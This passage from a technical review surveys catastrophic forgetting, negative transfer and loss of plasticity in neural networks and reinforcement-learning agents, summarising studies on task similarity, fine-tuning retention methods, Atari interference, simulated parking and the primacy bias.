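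| Empirical Fisher | 83.3% | 817 s |
| Empirical Fisher, gradients averaged over batches before squaring | 83.4% | 667 s |

Any version of EWC is far better than none, and an exact calculation on a few hundred images takes little compute. But the best λ can differ by orders of magnitude between versions, so a value copied from another paper may not work. Poor published results for EWC may be due more to the implementation than to the method.

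### Why half-similar tasks can be the worst

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that forgetting was worst when the new task was moderately similar to the old one, not when it was most different. They trained image classifiers on one task, then on a second task made by blending the first task's images and labels with those of a very different task. When they varied the proportions, the intermediate blends caused the most forgetting.

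Their explanation has the same two factors as the two-weight model. Suppose that the network's features (the quantities computed by its hidden layers) stay fixed after the first task and only the output weights change. Training on new inputs x′ then changes the output on an old input x by

Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x, x′) · ∂L/∂f(x′)

where Θ(x, x′) is the inner product of the features of x and x′. If the new task's features don't overlap with the old ones, Θ is zero and the old outputs stay put. If the new task is the same as the old one, the network already gets it right and the error term is close to zero. Forgetting needs both overlap and error.

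The blending experiment also works with two weights. Let the old task be the input (1, 0) with target 1, as before, and blend it with the input (0, 1) with target −1. If m is the new task's share of the blend, the error on the blend is m and the overlap with the old input is 1 − m. After training on the blend, the output on the old input has fallen by

m(1 − m) / (m² + (1 − m)²)

So the output drops from 1 to 0.7 when the share is 25% or 75%, and to 0.5 when it is 50%. At 100% it doesn't drop.

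Forgetting depends on how similar the tasks are in the network's representation, which may not match the similarity a person sees. Ramasesh and colleagues trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart, and it forgot more when the second task was about animals than when it was about objects. But a network that first learned two animals and two objects together forgot more about the objects when the second task was also about objects. Ramasesh and colleagues argue that training had not required the first network to represent animals and objects differently, so an animal task overlapped heavily with what it had learned. To check this, they added an "other" category of random images to the first task so that the network would represent unfamiliar images differently, and this reduced the forgetting.

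Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, found the same pattern in a two-layer network simple enough to analyse mathematically. Its hidden layer can change during training, so the result doesn't depend on fixed features. In a follow-up, *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022), Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues explain the mechanism. Their network has two hidden units and a separate output for each task. Each task needs only one unit, so the network has enough units for both. After training on the first task, one unit performs the task and the other is nearly inactive.

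If the second task is the same as the first, the network keeps using the unit it used for the first task, which does no lasting harm. If the tasks are unrelated, it mostly recruits the idle unit. If they are moderately similar, the busy unit already points roughly the right way, so gradient descent partly retunes it and makes up the difference with the idle one. This ruins the first task even though the network has spare capacity. Forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity because the network is more likely to reuse the busy unit when the tasks are similar, but reuse does more damage when they differ.

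### Tasks that look alike but need different answers

Tasks can be similar in how their inputs look or in the responses those inputs call for. Bell and Lawrence (2021), in *Behavioral experiments for understanding catastrophic forgetting*, separated the two by training small networks to classify synthetic images of stripes by how closely the stripes were spaced. When the boundary between the two classes moved from task to task, the loss on the first task rose from 0.087 to 1.412 after training on the second. When the boundary stayed the same and only the angle of the stripes changed, the loss barely rose, from 0.076 to 0.079.

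*Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* supports this with a theoretical analysis of a linear model. It finds that similar inputs with dissimilar required outputs are catastrophic for both retention and transfer, while dissimilar inputs with similar required outputs are relatively benign. The original two-weight example has the catastrophic combination, since its inputs overlap by 0.6 and its targets are opposites.

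Curricula are at risk of this kind of forgetting because their stages often look alike but need different actions. On the square just east of the start, the best move is east in the empty room and up in the walled room, yet the two pictures differ only in four squares of wall. An engineer who makes each environment only slightly different from the last to encourage transfer may be creating the conditions in which networks forget most. However, the evidence comes from classifiers and simple models, so it justifies testing for forgetting but not predicting how much an agent will forget.

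Bell and Lawrence also found that, across random pairs of tasks, the largest entry in the new task's first gradient strongly predicted how much the network would later forget. The result held for handwritten digits and for a larger network trained on photos. An engineer could compute this number before starting the next stage of a curriculum, as a possible early warning, although gradients in reinforcement learning are much noisier.

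### Which layers change

In three common types of image network, Ramasesh and colleagues found that forgetting occurred mostly in the layers near the output. Activations in the layers near the input barely changed after the network learned a second task, while those near the output changed a lot. Resetting the layers nearest the output to their values from the end of the first task restored much more of the lost accuracy than resetting the same number nearest the input. Freezing the layers nearest the input during the second task had little effect on how well the network learned it.

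Part of the damage comes from the new output layer, which starts with random weights and sends poor gradients to the layers below. Training only this layer for up to five passes over the data before training the whole network reduced forgetting without hurting performance on the second task.

Tasks may not always conflict in the later layers. In the shuffled-digit experiments, Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared which weights mattered to each task after training with EWC. With a large shuffle, the tasks used different weights near the input and shared weights near the output, because shuffling moved the pixels but kept the same ten possible answers. Photos of different objects, by contrast, have similar edges and textures but different labels. The three rooms are more like the photos, so an agent that learned them in sequence would probably change most in its later layers.

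### What happens to a feature

Measures of whole layers don't show what happened to a particular piece of knowledge. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) treats each feature as a vector in a layer's activation space, whose length shows how strongly the layer represents the feature. Later layers recover the feature by projecting the activations onto a readout direction. New training can damage the feature in three ways: its vector can turn towards another feature's, shrink, or move without a matching change in the readout direction.

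Turning and shrinking can reduce what Masip and colleagues call allocated capacity:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and later layers can read it perfectly. If two features of length 1 have an inner product of 0.6, each has a capacity of 1/1.36, or about 0.74. If one of them then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.41.

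Later layers can't restore capacity that a feature has lost. But if the feature still has its full capacity and only the readout is misaligned, realigning the readout recovers the performance. This could help explain why some networks that score close to zero on an old task relearn it quickly and others don't, though this explanation still needs a direct test.

In Masip and colleagues' simplified model, features that the new task doesn't use receive no gradient and stay intact. However, weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks all the weights, also shrinks these features, so it can cause forgetting even between tasks with nothing in common. The worst case is a feature that both tasks use with opposite meanings. In their experiments, greater depth also made forgetting worse, and they suggest that a change in an early layer disturbs every feature built on top of it.

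In the model, the features are known in advance and training moves them directly, which isn't true of real networks. As a first step beyond the model, Masip and colleagues traced individual features through a larger image network as it learned a sequence of photo tasks.

### Whether bigger networks forget less

Forgetting can happen even when a network has spare capacity, so adding more does not necessarily help. Ramasesh and colleagues varied the width of their image networks across a roughly tenfold range in the number of weights. Wider networks did better on each task but forgot roughly the same proportion of the first one. However, Lee and colleagues cite work by Mirzadeh and others in which wider, shallower networks forgot less. *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model* (Goldfarb and Hand, 2025) proves that in a two-task linear model with enough surplus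 weights, learning the second task leaves the error on the first one low.

The disagreement is partly due to how much the tasks overlap. Two random directions in n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, so unrelated tasks hardly interfere in a very wide linear model. Goldfarb and Hand made their two tasks by randomly shuffling the inputs, which comes close to this ideal case, but two pictures of nearly the same room overlap however many weights the network has.

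*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) argues more generally that extra width reduces forgetting only when it makes the network "lazier", meaning that its features change less during training. Networks whose features changed a lot did well only if the tasks were very similar, and the best amount of change depended on how much the tasks differed. This would reconcile the results, because widening a network makes it lazier under some training settings but not others. By the same reasoning, pretraining might reduce forgetting if it supplies features that already suit the new tasks and so need little change.

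### Forgetting in a table

All of these results on similarity come from networks that learned to label or predict. Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same effect in agents that used Q-learning with a table, which stores a separate value for each action in each state. The agents learned to cross a maze-like graph from west to east in as few steps as possible. They trained for 2,500 episodes on one graph and then 2,500 on a distorted version, after which Graham tested them on the original. Graham ran 100 trials for each of three graph sizes, with ten levels of distortion.

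Graham found no statistically significant evidence that similarity had an effect of its own. Forgetting varied by up to about 7,000 steps. If anything, average forgetting at the two smaller sizes was highest for very similar and very different graphs, but few graphs fell at those extremes. This is the reverse of the pattern in networks.

The design would have made a real effect hard to see. Graham measured forgetting as the absolute change in the number of steps, so an agent that improved on the original graph counted as having forgotten. The test was also noisy, because the agents chose each move with a probability that depended on its value. With the thesis's settings, an agent with perfect values twenty moves from the goal would choose a step closer over a step away only about 56% of the time. Many of the extra steps may have had nothing to do with forgetting.

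Even a cleaner experiment might not have found the pattern, because tables forget differently from networks. An update to a table changes only one entry. In terms of the two-weight model, each entry has its own axis, so different entries have zero overlap. A new task can damage an old one only by overwriting entries that both tasks use, and those entries overlap completely. Tables therefore lack the partial overlap that makes intermediate similarity so harmful in a network.

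If the state is a picture of the whole board, a table stores values for the empty room and the walled room in separate entries. Training in the walled room then can't damage what the agent learned in the empty one, or benefit from it. If the state is only the agent's position, the rooms share an entry for each square they have in common, and training in the walled room replaces the old values for the squares the agent visits. A network trained on the pictures lies between these extremes. It can apply what it learned in the first room to the second, and for the same reason, training in the second can damage what it learned in the first.

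## Forgetting when the agent generates its own training data

In the experiments on sums and images, the experimenter chose the training data. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions determine which states it visits, so every change to the policy also changes the data. An agent can therefore stop practising a skill even when its environment stays the same, and it can forget one part of an environment while training on another.

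### Skills the agent stops practising

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy world small enough to follow this process by hand. An agent must walk right along a line from home to an apple M squares away, then walk back. Each step earns 1 in the correct direction and −1 in the wrong one, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent sees only the number −c on the way out and c on the way back. It steps right with probability σ(wo + b), where o is the number it sees, w and b are its two weights, and σ turns any score into a probability. The agent has already learned the way back before it trains on the round trip.

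How much of that skill survives depends on c. Suppose the agent learned the way back from weights of zero, until it stepped left 98% of the time. If c is 0.1, the observation is so small that nearly all the learning went into b, which has the same effect in both directions. The agent therefore also steps left 98% of the time on the way out. Training on the way out raises the score there, and every increase also raises the score on the way back by a fraction

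(1 − c²) / (1 + c²)

of the same amount, which is 0.98 here. If the apple is 30 squares away, the agent has to step right about 65% of the time to reach it in 100 steps. By then it also steps right about 61% of the time on the way back, which is the wrong direction. It has lost the skill before it regularly reaches the states where it could practise it.

The fraction is the overlap between the two inputs, as in the earlier two-weight model. With c = 1 it is zero, so training on the way out does not affect what the agent has learned for the way back. In experiments with a simple policy-gradient method, Wołczyk and colleagues found more forgetting when c was small and when the apple was further away. Reinforcement learning adds a delay, because the agent gets no data for relearning the way back until it can reach the apple.

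### The state coverage gap and the imperfect cloning gap

Wołczyk and colleagues call the states near the start of an episode Close, and the states that an agent can reach only through them Far. They describe two situations in which training on Close ruins a skill on Far:

- In a state coverage gap, the pretrained agent does well on Far but has never learned Close. The apple-fetching agent has this gap.
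- In an imperfect cloning gap, the pretrained agent is a slightly flawed copy of one that does well everywhere. Its early mistakes keep it from reaching Far often, and its policy there gets worse while training corrects those mistakes.

Forgetting matters here even if only performance on the target environment counts, because the target requires the forgotten skill. In the locked-door room, an agent that had learned only to walk from the door to the exit would face a state coverage gap once it had to start by fetching the key.

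Plain fine-tuning simply continues training in the new environment. Wołczyk and colleagues compared it with four ways of protecting the old skill:

- EWC holds important weights near their old values.
- Behavioural cloning adds a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy in stored states from the earlier training.
- Kickstarting applies the same penalty in the states that the agent is visiting now.
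- Episodic memory keeps old experience permanently in the replay buffer, so it needs an off-policy method.

They tested the imperfect cloning gap in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels each time. The pretrained network had learned to copy AutoAscend, a rule-based program, from 115 billion moves, but it rarely got past the first level. After fine-tuning with a version of PPO, they played 1,000 games with the final agent from each run:

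| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained, before fine-tuning | 5,218 |
| Trained from scratch | 776 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 3,976 |
| Fine-tuning with behavioural cloning | 7,610 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 |

Plain fine-tuning destroyed most of the network's abilities and left it slightly worse than one that had never been pretrained. With kickstarting, the same network doubled its score. Pretraining mattered too, since an earlier agent that used kickstarting without it scored only 2,090, though with a smaller network. The runs with retention methods also dropped a bonus for varied actions that plain fine-tuning kept, which may account for some of the difference between them.

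The other two tests had a state coverage gap. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many trap-filled rooms and few rewards, Wołczyk and colleagues pretrained an agent from the seventh room onwards and then fine-tuned it from the first. The agent took about 20 million steps to get back to the seventh room. During that time, its success rate there fell considerably and never fully recovered. The success rate stayed steady for agents with behavioural cloning or EWC.

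In the third test, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall, all in one episode. The agent had already mastered the last two stages before fine-tuning. After 100,000 steps of plain fine-tuning, its success rate on the final stage was zero, although the policy still gave a high probability to some of the right actions. Overall, it performed almost the same as an agent trained from scratch. With behavioural cloning, the fine-tuned agent completed all four stages in 80% of episodes.

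Two further experiments support the explanation that the agent lost its skills because it didn't practise them. In one, Wołczyk and colleagues varied the number of new stages before the known ones. Plain fine-tuning had a forward transfer of 0.18 on the final stage with one new stage, and none with four. Behavioural cloning stayed at 0.93 or above throughout. In the other, the known stages came first, so the agent practised them from the beginning. It didn't forget them, and plain fine-tuning did as well as the retention methods.

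Forgetting can occur even when old and new states don't differ much. In another sequence, the new stages were copies of the known ones with a constant added to the observations. Adding 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 or more erased the old skills.

The best retention method depended on where the pretrained policy was reliable. Kickstarting worked best in NetHack but failed completely when there was a state coverage gap, because it made the agent copy the old policy in states where that policy was useless. It also did poorly on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle deep in the NetHack dungeon, which the agent didn't reach early in fine-tuning. Behavioural cloning did better there because it rehearsed the puzzle from stored games. In the robot test, 100 stored examples were enough to preserve good performance, though it dropped more at the start. All these methods can do harm if the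 pretrained policy is poor, because they keep the agent from improving on it.

### Errors that spread between value estimates

Value-based methods can also spread errors, because they train estimates on other estimates. In the empty room, the final move into the exit has an action value of 1 and the move before it 0.9. If training elsewhere lowers the estimate for the final move to 0.5, the next update to the estimate for the earlier move pulls it towards 0.45. In a supervised task, the training target would still be 0.9, so further training would repair the error instead of spreading it.

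Accidental changes of this kind are common. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often an update changes which action has the highest estimated value. In a DQN agent playing Atari games, a single update changed that action in about 10% of states. The researchers informally asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median answer was 1,000.

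*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) describes how such changes can compound. An update changes the values of states outside its batch, which changes the actions the policy prefers there, and both effects then distort the next update. The proposed remedy penalizes changes to the network's outputs on a second batch of states. It improved learning speed or final performance in a range of simple games and simulated robot tasks.

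Not all of this comes from reinforcement learning. Schaul and colleagues fixed the data partway through training, and in another test also replaced the estimated targets with actual returns. In both cases, the action the agent rated best kept changing at a similar rate. The rate fell sharply only when they trained just a linear function, so the main cause is probably deep networks with noisy updates. The changes can also help, because they make the agent try different actions. When Schaul and colleagues removed most of these changes along with all deliberate random actions, performance collapsed in most games, so suppressing every accidental change could hurt exploration.

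Self-generated data also help an agent by letting it correct its own mistakes. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes pairs of identical networks that trained on the same stream of data, with only one network in each pair choosing the actions. The other, passive network generally failed to learn well. After 100 million steps, the two networks in a pair preferred different actions in more than 75% of states, on average across 57 Atari games. An active agent that overrates an action will tend to take it, get a poor result and lower its estimate, whereas a passive agent may never see that result.

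Value estimates can become much less accurate at the start of fine-tuning. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) pretrained agents on stored data, then trained them online without it. The agents soon met unfamiliar states and actions, which cautious pretraining had given low values. Updates spread these low values to the preceding states, a process Zhou and colleagues call a "downward spiral". On a simulated kitchen task, two of three standard methods fell to nearly 0% success and didn't recover. Prediction error stayed small on the new data but grew on the old data, so monitoring only the new data would have missed the damage.

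The remedy was to fill the buffer with 5,000 steps of experience from the frozen pretrained policy before training began. Agents then trained with a standard online method learned faster and ended up performing better than agents trained with existing methods, including those that kept the old data. A short warm-up may therefore sometimes be enough, which narrows the advice from Wołczyk and colleagues to use retention methods routinely.

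Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) found in *Freeze, Don't Clone* that the policy can also erode. Many pretrained agents keep imitating the actions in their buffer. This preserves the old behaviour while the buffer contains the old data, but without that data the agent imitates its own recent actions and loses the variety of actions it had learned. Islam and colleagues instead froze the network that had learned the old behaviour and let the rest of the agent keep learning. This improved results for three algorithms across 35 simulated tasks. In the tasks with two cubes, final success was 0.85 if imitation stopped at the start of fine-tuning and 0.40 if it never stopped. Freezing worked only when the network could represent several good actions for the same state.

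Behavioural cloning thus worked for the robot arm in one study but made similar agents fail in the other, because the robot arm copied its old policy in old states, while the agents that failed copied their own recent behaviour.

The value function may be less worth protecting than the policy. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) compared pretrained and randomly initialized value functions on six tasks, starting from the same pretrained policy. Pretraining the value function made little or no difference to the final result, and on several tasks it did harm. Wołczyk and colleagues likewise applied their retention methods only to the policy.

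### Interference within a single game

Direct training doesn't avoid these problems, because a single environment can contain many stages that need different skills. In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) studied a version of Rainbow, an improved DQN, with an added reward for exploring. The agent reached 6,600 points in Montezuma's Revenge and then stopped improving.

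Researchers copied the network of an agent that had plateaued at 6,600 points into a new agent, called the Memento agent, which began every episode where the original had got stuck. The Memento agent reliably got further and reached a maximum of 14,500 points. An agent with random initial weights also got past the plateau from the same position. The original did not get past 6,600 points even with longer training or a network as large as both agents' combined.

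The pattern held across the Atari games. With ordinary Rainbow agents, the Memento agent beat the original in 75% of games, with a median gain of 25%. Training the original for twice as long gave a median gain of only 3.3%. Doubling the size of the original's network gave a gain of 7.4% according to the main text of Fedus and colleagues' paper, but no gain according to an appendix.

They also measured interference more directly by dividing games into segments by score, training on one segment at a time with the targets held fixed, and checking the prediction errors in the others. In Pong, training on one segment generally reduced the errors elsewhere, but in Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in all the others. This is consistent with the Memento agent's results, since it made little progress in Pong and a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

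The 25% gain probably overstates the effect of interference. The Memento agent doesn't have to remember how to reach its starting point, and all of its data come from beyond the plateau. Fedus and colleagues reply that the original agent's buffer also contained experience from beyond the plateau, but it may still have had too little. The starting point was also the position where the original agent reached its highest score in a sampled game, and that game could have been a lucky one. When the Memento agent started from a variety of such positions, the median gain was 11.9%, though more of the games improved.

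OpenAI Five is harder to explain. Dota 2 also has many sub-skills that could interfere with each other, yet one agent learned them together. It played partly against its own past versions, which could exploit anything it had forgotten, and each update used a huge batch of varied experience. But an agent in Montezuma's Revenge also has to keep using its old skills, because every game starts in the same room and it fails at once if it forgets the early rooms. Varied opponents may force a network to learn several ways of doing the same thing, which could be harder to forget than a single way, but this is conjecture.

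An agent that plays the early rooms in every game can still get unbalanced training. Rainbow more often samples moves with large prediction errors, and Fedus and colleagues found that its training data swung between segments of the game. Uniform sampling might not fully solve this, because an agent can spend much more time exploring the newest segment than passing through the old ones.

Later work has found forgetting in much simpler problems. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, trained DQN on four small control problems and games with buffers of 32 to 10,000 moves. With the usual activation functions (the rules that turn a unit's input into its output), performance dropped sharply as the buffer shrank. A large buffer had been hiding the forgetting. They then replaced those functions with a bell-shaped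 one:

h / (1 + |x/a|ᵈ)

Here x is the unit's input, h sets the height of the bell, a sets its width, and d sets how steep its sides are. The function's output and slope are close to zero for most inputs, so an update for one state changes the network's output for few others. Performance stayed high even with small buffers. The new function also improved results on ten Atari games with a buffer of one million moves, which suggests that large buffers do not remove all interference.

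*Clustering-Based Weight Orthogonalization for Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly attributes slow learning within a single task to the agent repeatedly forgetting and relearning parts of its policy. Shen and colleagues found with language models that the order in which an agent produces its data can by itself cause forgetting. In their maths example, shuffling the same solutions before training reduced the unrecovered loss from 7.9 points to 3.6.

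An agent can therefore forget under either a curriculum or direct training. If direct training stops improving the agent, it may need easier environments first, or it may be forgetting how to handle early parts of the target environment as it learns later ones.

### Four parking angles

A replay buffer can delay forgetting without preventing it. Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) found this using simulated parking in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A car had to enter a marked space without crashing. The four environments differed only in the angle of the spaces: perpendicular, 25° diagonal, 50° diagonal and parallel. Agents trained on them in that order, spending 500,000 steps in each environment.

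Nolle and colleagues compared PPO, SAC and Drama. Drama is a model-based method that learns to simulate the environment and trains a PPO agent inside the simulation. They tuned the settings and designed the reward for perpendicular parking only, because an engineer may not know the later tasks in advance. The results are averages over five runs for PPO and SAC and three for Drama.

When training moved to the 25° spaces, PPO and Drama quickly lost most of their ability to park in the perpendicular ones. SAC kept it until about step 1.25 million. Its replay buffer held one million moves, so it discarded nothing until step 1 million, when half of its data still came from perpendicular parking. That share fell to a quarter by step 1.25 million and to zero by 1.5 million. The timing supports the idea that old data had protected the skill. Comparing SAC runs with different buffer sizes would test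 this more directly, because SAC and PPO also differ in other ways.

Drama's learned simulation did not visibly protect against forgetting. Nolle and colleagues suggest that knowledge of how the car moves may carry over between angles, but that the policy is still specific to the current task.

They then trained agents on all four angles together, drawing one at random for each episode, for two million steps in total. All three methods reached success rates similar to those of specialists trained for 500,000 steps on one angle. A single network could therefore handle all four angles, so the sequential agents hadn't simply run out of capacity.

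PPO has no buffer of old data, so Nolle and colleagues tried to protect it with EWC. They used a version that keeps one running total of the Fisher information instead of a separate record for each task. A decay factor γ sets how much of the old total remains when a new task is added, and λ is the strength of the penalty:

| λ | γ | Forward transfer | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No EWC | – | 0.058 | −0.904 |
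| 10 | 0.9 | 0.031 | −0.820 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.067 | −0.818 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.062 | −0.813 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.062 | −0.773 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.062 | −0.764 |

Success rates can't exceed 1, so a backward transfer of −0.904 means that PPO averaged at least 90% on the first three angles just after training on each, and less than 10% at the end. The best EWC setting improved backward transfer to −0.764, which is still severe forgetting, and some of that improvement could come from learning the tasks less well initially. The values of λ cover only a twentyfold range, so a wider search might do better, though the strongest penalty already halved forward transfer.

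Nolle and colleagues also reversed the order, starting training with parallel parking. The agents then did worse on the diagonal and perpendicular spaces than both specialists and agents trained in the original order. One interpretation they offer is that parallel parking left a bias that made the later tasks harder to learn, which would be a form of negative transfer.

But parallel parking was also a badly designed task. The reward depended on the direction the car faced, so a car that was in the space but pointing backwards had to turn through 180° to earn the full reward. When trained on this task alone, PPO levelled off at a success rate of about 60%, even after a million steps. When Nolle and colleagues rewarded both directions equally, the car learned to stop beside the space. It parked successfully only after they also retuned the training settings. The reversed sequence used the original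 reward and settings, so its poor results may be due to a first task that the agents never learned properly, rather than to the order of the tasks.

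## How earlier training can hinder later learning

The parking agents that began with parallel spaces did worse on the later angles than specialists did. Forgetting didn't cause this, because the agents had not yet learned those angles. Earlier training can hinder later learning through negative transfer, in which training on one task makes an agent worse at learning a particular new one, or through loss of plasticity, in which the agent gets worse at learning anything new.

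### Telling the failures apart

Researchers measure forgetting by comparing an agent with its own past performance, and negative transfer by comparing it with a fresh agent given the same training. An agent that has lost plasticity does worse than fresh agents on new tasks in general, and the gap usually grows with further training. An experimenter therefore has to test the agent on more than one new task to distinguish loss of plasticity from negative transfer.

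A network with frozen weights is the extreme case of perfect memory with no ability to learn. Meinert and colleagues warn that an agent can appear stable simply because it has stopped updating. But an agent can also remember everything, keep updating and still learn badly. Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024), in *Reset & Distill*, measured transfer and forgetting on sequences of simulated robot-arm tasks. Transfer here is the agent's success rate on a task just after training there, minus a fresh agent's. They chose an "Easy" sequence with very little negative transfer and a "Hard" one with a lot. These are the results for two kinds of SAC agent, averaged over 10 seeds:

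| Agent | Sequence | Transfer | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | Easy | −0.096 | 0.900 |
| ClonEx | Easy | −0.057 | 0.015 |
| Plain fine-tuning | Hard | −0.500 | 0.504 |
| ClonEx | Hard | −0.513 | 0.005 |

ClonEx protects old skills with behavioural cloning, and it almost eliminated forgetting on both sequences. But on the Hard sequence, its success rate on new tasks averaged about 51 percentage points below a fresh agent's. By contrast, an agent trained with plain fine-tuning on the Easy sequence learned each task almost as well as a fresh agent, then forgot nearly all of what it had learned.

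Loss of plasticity can occur without forgetting or negative transfer, because it can happen in a single environment, where the agent has no old task to forget and no new one to transfer to.

### How common negative transfer is

Ahn and colleagues selected 24 robot-arm tasks that a fresh agent can master within three million steps, and sorted them into eight groups by name. They trained each agent on one task for three million steps and then on a second task for another three million. With 39 pairings of groups, 10 seeds and two algorithms, this came to 780 runs.

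Negative transfer was widespread, generally worse with PPO than with SAC, and dependent on the order of the tasks. With SAC, the pushing tasks did little harm to the learning of later tasks but were often learned less well when they came second. The sweeping tasks both caused negative transfer and were affected by it, while the plate-sliding tasks rarely caused it or were affected by it. On a shuffled sequence of eight randomly chosen tasks, average transfer under plain fine-tuning was −0.193 for SAC and −0.425 for PPO. PPO appeared to forget much less than SAC on that sequence (0.336 against 0.777), but it had learned fewer of the tasks in the first place.

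Loss of plasticity alone doesn't explain this effect, as one three-task sequence shows. Agents were trained to sweep an object into place, then to push one past a wall, then to close a window. Agents with no earlier training learn the pushing task easily, but both SAC and PPO agents failed at it completely after the sweeping task. They then did much better on the window task. If they had lost their general ability to learn, they should have struggled with that task too.

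The usual signs of lost plasticity also conflicted during the pushing task. Many units were inactive and the features had low rank, but the weights were still changing a lot and the loss surface had not flattened. Ahn and colleagues tried four remedies, each aimed at one of these signs, but none brought success on the task close to that of an agent with no earlier training. *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the published version of the study, adds that methods designed to increase positive transfer also failed to solve the problem.

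A further test suggests that the network failed because of what it had learned earlier, not because its ability to learn was damaged. Ahn and colleagues used Progress & Compress, an older method in which one network learns the new task, a second stores old knowledge, and an "adaptor" feeds the stored features to the learner. On the same three tasks, the agent learned the pushing task only when they both reset the learner and removed the adaptor. A network with fresh weights still failed if it received the old features as input. This is good causal evidence, though it comes from one sequence of tasks and one algorithm.

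### Features left over from an earlier stage

Why would a network keep using features that don't suit its new task? Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in an image classifier, where they could control the data exactly. They trained it for 2,500 passes over the CIFAR-10 photos. For the last 1,500 passes, the data were complete and correct. For the first 1,000, they altered the data in one of three ways and gradually removed the alteration:

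| Data in the first 1,000 passes | Final training error | Final test error |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 0.17% | 14.8% |
| Random labels, redrawn on every pass | 0.19% | 16.8% |
| Wrong labels that stay the same until corrected | 0.20% | 19.2% |
| A small share of the photos, growing steadily | 0.18% | 23.4% |

All four networks eventually fitted the training photos almost perfectly, but early training on altered data made them perform worse on new photos, even after fifteen hundred passes over good data. The growing dataset gave the worst result. It meets Bengio and colleagues' formal definition of a curriculum, because the variety of photos grew and no photo's weight ever decreased. Starting with narrow data can therefore harm performance on new data even when training scores are almost perfect. The result doesn't show that easy-to-hard training is harmful, because the early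 photos were selected at random rather than for being easy.

Igl and colleagues propose that a network reuses old features, which they call "legacy features", if they are at all relevant, even when better ones exist. To test this, they trained networks for 700 passes on data with a fixed share of correct examples, then for 800 on the full data. They measured how useful the early features were by freezing them and training only a new output layer. Nearly useless features, which gave about 30% accuracy, did little harm to the final result, while those that gave around 60% caused a marked drop. Forgetting is likewise worst between moderately similar tasks, and the explanation in both cases is that the network partly reuses what it has.

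The same result is evidence against inactive units being the main cause here. If early training had damaged the units, the networks with the worst early data should have recovered least, but they recovered well.

A damaged network still gives good outputs on its training data, so a fresh network can learn from them. When Igl and colleagues trained a fresh network only to copy a damaged network's outputs on the training photos, it reached normal test accuracy. They used this result to build ITER, a method for agents that periodically trains a new network to imitate the current policy and value function, then replaces the old network with it. ITER improved PPO's performance in a grid world with up to four connected rooms and, on average, on unseen levels of six video games. The evidence for legacy features is weaker in agents than in the classifier, because training a fresh network to copy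 an old one can improve test accuracy even when the data never changed.

### The primacy bias

An agent can also train too much on its first few experiences. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) let a SAC agent control a simulated four-legged robot for 100 moves, updated it 100,000 times on those moves, then resumed normal training. Almost a million moves later, the agent still had not recovered.

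That setup is unrealistic, but an agent trained with nine updates per move, which is much closer to normal practice, also performed poorly. A fresh agent with the same settings improved rapidly when given the first agent's replay buffer, and approached the best possible performance. So the first agent had collected good enough data but couldn't learn from it.

Nikishin and colleagues describe this as overfitting to early experience. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues repeated the experiment on an easier task and found a different cause (*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, 2024). Their agents collected 1,000 moves and then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates. In this task, each step earns at most 1 and γ is 0.99, so no true action value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The agents' estimates diverged to extreme values even for moves in the buffer, which an overfitted network would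 have got right.

Their explanation starts with actions the agent has never tried. If the network overrates one of these, the error enters the training targets for other actions, and the optimiser's momentum amplifies it. Hussing and colleagues therefore divided the value network's features x by their length before the last layer:

f(x) = x / ‖x‖

The earlier layers can then no longer inflate the estimates. This change alone stopped the divergence, and the agent began learning as soon as normal training resumed. In ordinary training on 15 control tasks, agents with the change did about as well with 8 updates per move as agents with regular resets did with 32.

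This is the clearest causal evidence for any of the mechanisms, because removing a single suspected cause makes the failure go away. The name "primacy" is slightly misleading, since without the change, estimates in ordinary training diverged at arbitrary times, not only early on. Agents in these experiments eventually recovered from the initial overtraining, but slowly. The results may not carry over to PPO, which makes only a few passes over each batch and doesn't train on values for untried actions.

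An easy first stage also gives a network many updates on a narrow range of states. Neither study tested a curriculum, but it would make sense to watch the value estimates early in one.

### Inactive units, large weights and merged features

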